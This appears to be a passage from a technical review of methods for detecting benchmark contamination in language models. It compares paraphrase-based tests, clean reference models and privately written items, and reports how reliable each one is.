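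Zhang and colleagues then tested ten public models on six popular benchmarks. Of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, 24 exceeded their threshold for contamination, when about three would do so by chance. But this test included no clean models or clean items, so the 24 results are evidence that the original wording had an advantage, but not that memorisation caused it. The original wording gave clean models no advantage on WMDP, but it might on HellaSwag or ARC.

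### Do these methods still work?

Both methods date from 2024, and their developers validated them on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Xiao and Cheng reanalysed ConStat's published results using a simpler measure. They subtracted the clean Llama 2 model's drop in score on paraphrases from the drop of each model trained from it. The difference was 18.7 points after standard training on test items, 6.2 points after a single pass, and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's official training set. The last figure is reassuring, but it comes from only two models.

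This test also failed to detect models trained on paraphrases, with a result of −9.1 points. Comparing paraphrases with newly written items detected them, with a gap of 33.4 points. Among 47 public models, only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark stood out in the comparisons with both paraphrases and new items. These results support the approach, but the data are the same as in 2024, so they cannot show how well it works on newer models. Xiao and Cheng also warn that reinforcement learning in reasoning models may hide memorisation from performance-based tests.

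Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on two benchmarks with a variant of PaCoST that measures confidence by the probability of the model's output instead of the model's judgement of its own answer. The variant flagged one of the ten model-benchmark pairs, Phi-3-mini on ARC (p = 0.017), but this result is not significant after correction for ten tests. Phi-3-mini's accuracy was almost identical on the original and reworded questions, so its greater confidence in the original wording had not helped it answer correctly. Nobody knew whether these models had trained on the benchmarks, so the experiment does not show how often the variant detects real exposure.

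*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several other detection methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot yet verify exposure reliably. One method could detect exposure to a dataset as small as a typical benchmark, but only with a reference set that was similar to the benchmark and that the model had never trained on.

### Finding a clean reference

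*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists the need for a defensible reference as ConStat's main limitation, and notes that the method is statistical, not causal. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of ConStat's reference models against the others, they found four cases in which scores were inflated relative to newly written items, including by about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K. They removed that model but kept two others that they thought were probably contaminated.

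They argue that contaminated reference models only make the test more cautious, and that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. That is reasonable for rankings, but contaminated references are a serious problem when the aim is to separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording. If every reference model has memorised the benchmark as much as the suspect model has, the method will count the effect of memorisation as ordinary difficulty.

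Older models do not reliably provide an uncontaminated comparison. Xiao and Cheng examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for 9 of the benchmarks every model was recent enough to have trained on the test. In a larger collection of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K changed sign depending on the averaging method. Even their clean reference may be contaminated. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the developer of Llama 2 had reported contamination of the 70-billion-parameter version on HellaSwag, and the smaller version probably had similar training data.

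Researchers who can train models have a better option. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* continues the training of two identical copies of a model on the same background text in the same order, and adds the test items for only one of them. The difference between the copies shows the effect of the added exposure, whatever the model had trained on before, including the test items.

An evaluator who cannot train the model being tested can instead write new items that have never been public. Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 arithmetic problems and 40 science questions, and reworded them under the same rules as 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC. OLMo 2 7B lost 1.5 points on the reworded GSM8K items and 1.7 on the reworded private problems, so the public wording gave it no visible advantage. In a later run that scored the answer letters the models chose, two models lost 8.8 points on the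 reworded private science questions, which memorisation cannot explain.

Rewording may affect the private items differently from the public ones. Opoku and Banahene allow for this by widening their intervals by a stated margin, normally 2 points. None of their ten comparisons showed a clear effect of exposure, but the study could easily have missed one. With 200 public items and 60 private ones, their full rule would detect a 10-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits. With 800 public items and 200 private ones, it would detect that advantage in 58%.

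### What a clean reference cannot reveal

Even a perfect reference corrects only the fall in accuracy and misses the benefit of memorised answers that still work after rewording. To measure that benefit, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 GSM8K items in their original wording, then compared accuracy on those items with accuracy on 100 items left out of training. Relative to the left-out items, accuracy on the trained items rose by 25.2 points in the original wording and by 19.2 points in paraphrases the models had never trained on.

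Comparing originals with paraphrases can therefore detect only about 6 of the 25 points. It misses 76% of them, with an interval from 50% to 113%. One model gained more on the paraphrases than on the originals, so its result would have counted as evidence against memorisation. At the average rate, the 2 extra points in the worked example could accompany about 8 points of total inflation, but the ratio could be very different in a large model exposed to test items by accident.

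The researchers trained one model on ARC questions with their correct answers. Its score rose by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 points when they reworded the questions but kept the answer options. When they reworded the options as well, the gain was 24 points. Some of the model's memory therefore depended on the wording of the options, as Yang and colleagues' results on MMLU also suggest.

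### Additions that rule out other explanations

Running the original questions more than once shows how often a model's answers change when the wording does not. If 8% of answers change between two such runs and 12% change after a rewording, random variation can account for most of the changes. Faghih and colleagues removed this variation by always using the model's most probable output, but this method does not show how stable a model is when it samples its answers at random.

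Experiments that train models need repeated training runs too. When Opoku and Banahene trained each model four times, its gain on the original wording varied by 8 or 9 points between runs, and its gain on paraphrases varied by up to 16 points. A single run could have given a very different estimate of the share of hidden memorisation.

A study can test whether the paraphraser caused the fall in accuracy by using both human-written and machine-written paraphrases. If accuracy falls only on the machine-written set, the machine's style or semantic drift is a more likely cause than memorisation of the originals. If it falls equally on both, the style of one paraphraser cannot be the reason, although the originals may still be clearer than either set. Zhang and colleagues compared two paraphrasers, but both were language models. People can also change an item's meaning by mistake, so both sets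 need the same check for drift.

A model can cope with new wording and still have memorised test items, so a study can also test it on new items of the same kind and on a control benchmark. The models that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on rephrased GSM8K items passed the paraphrase test but did much worse than expected on new items of the same kind. This rules out sensitivity to wording as the main cause of the poor results and suggests that the models had learned particular items. If a model does well on the new items but badly on the control benchmark, it is more likely to have practised one style of test than to have memorised particular items.

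The more a comparison test differs from the original, the more possible explanations there are for a gap in scores. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its result on another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was responsible, because GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning while MathQA required it to choose an option immediately. An uncontaminated model of similar size and training, tested on both benchmarks, could show how much of the 36 points comes from the difference in format.
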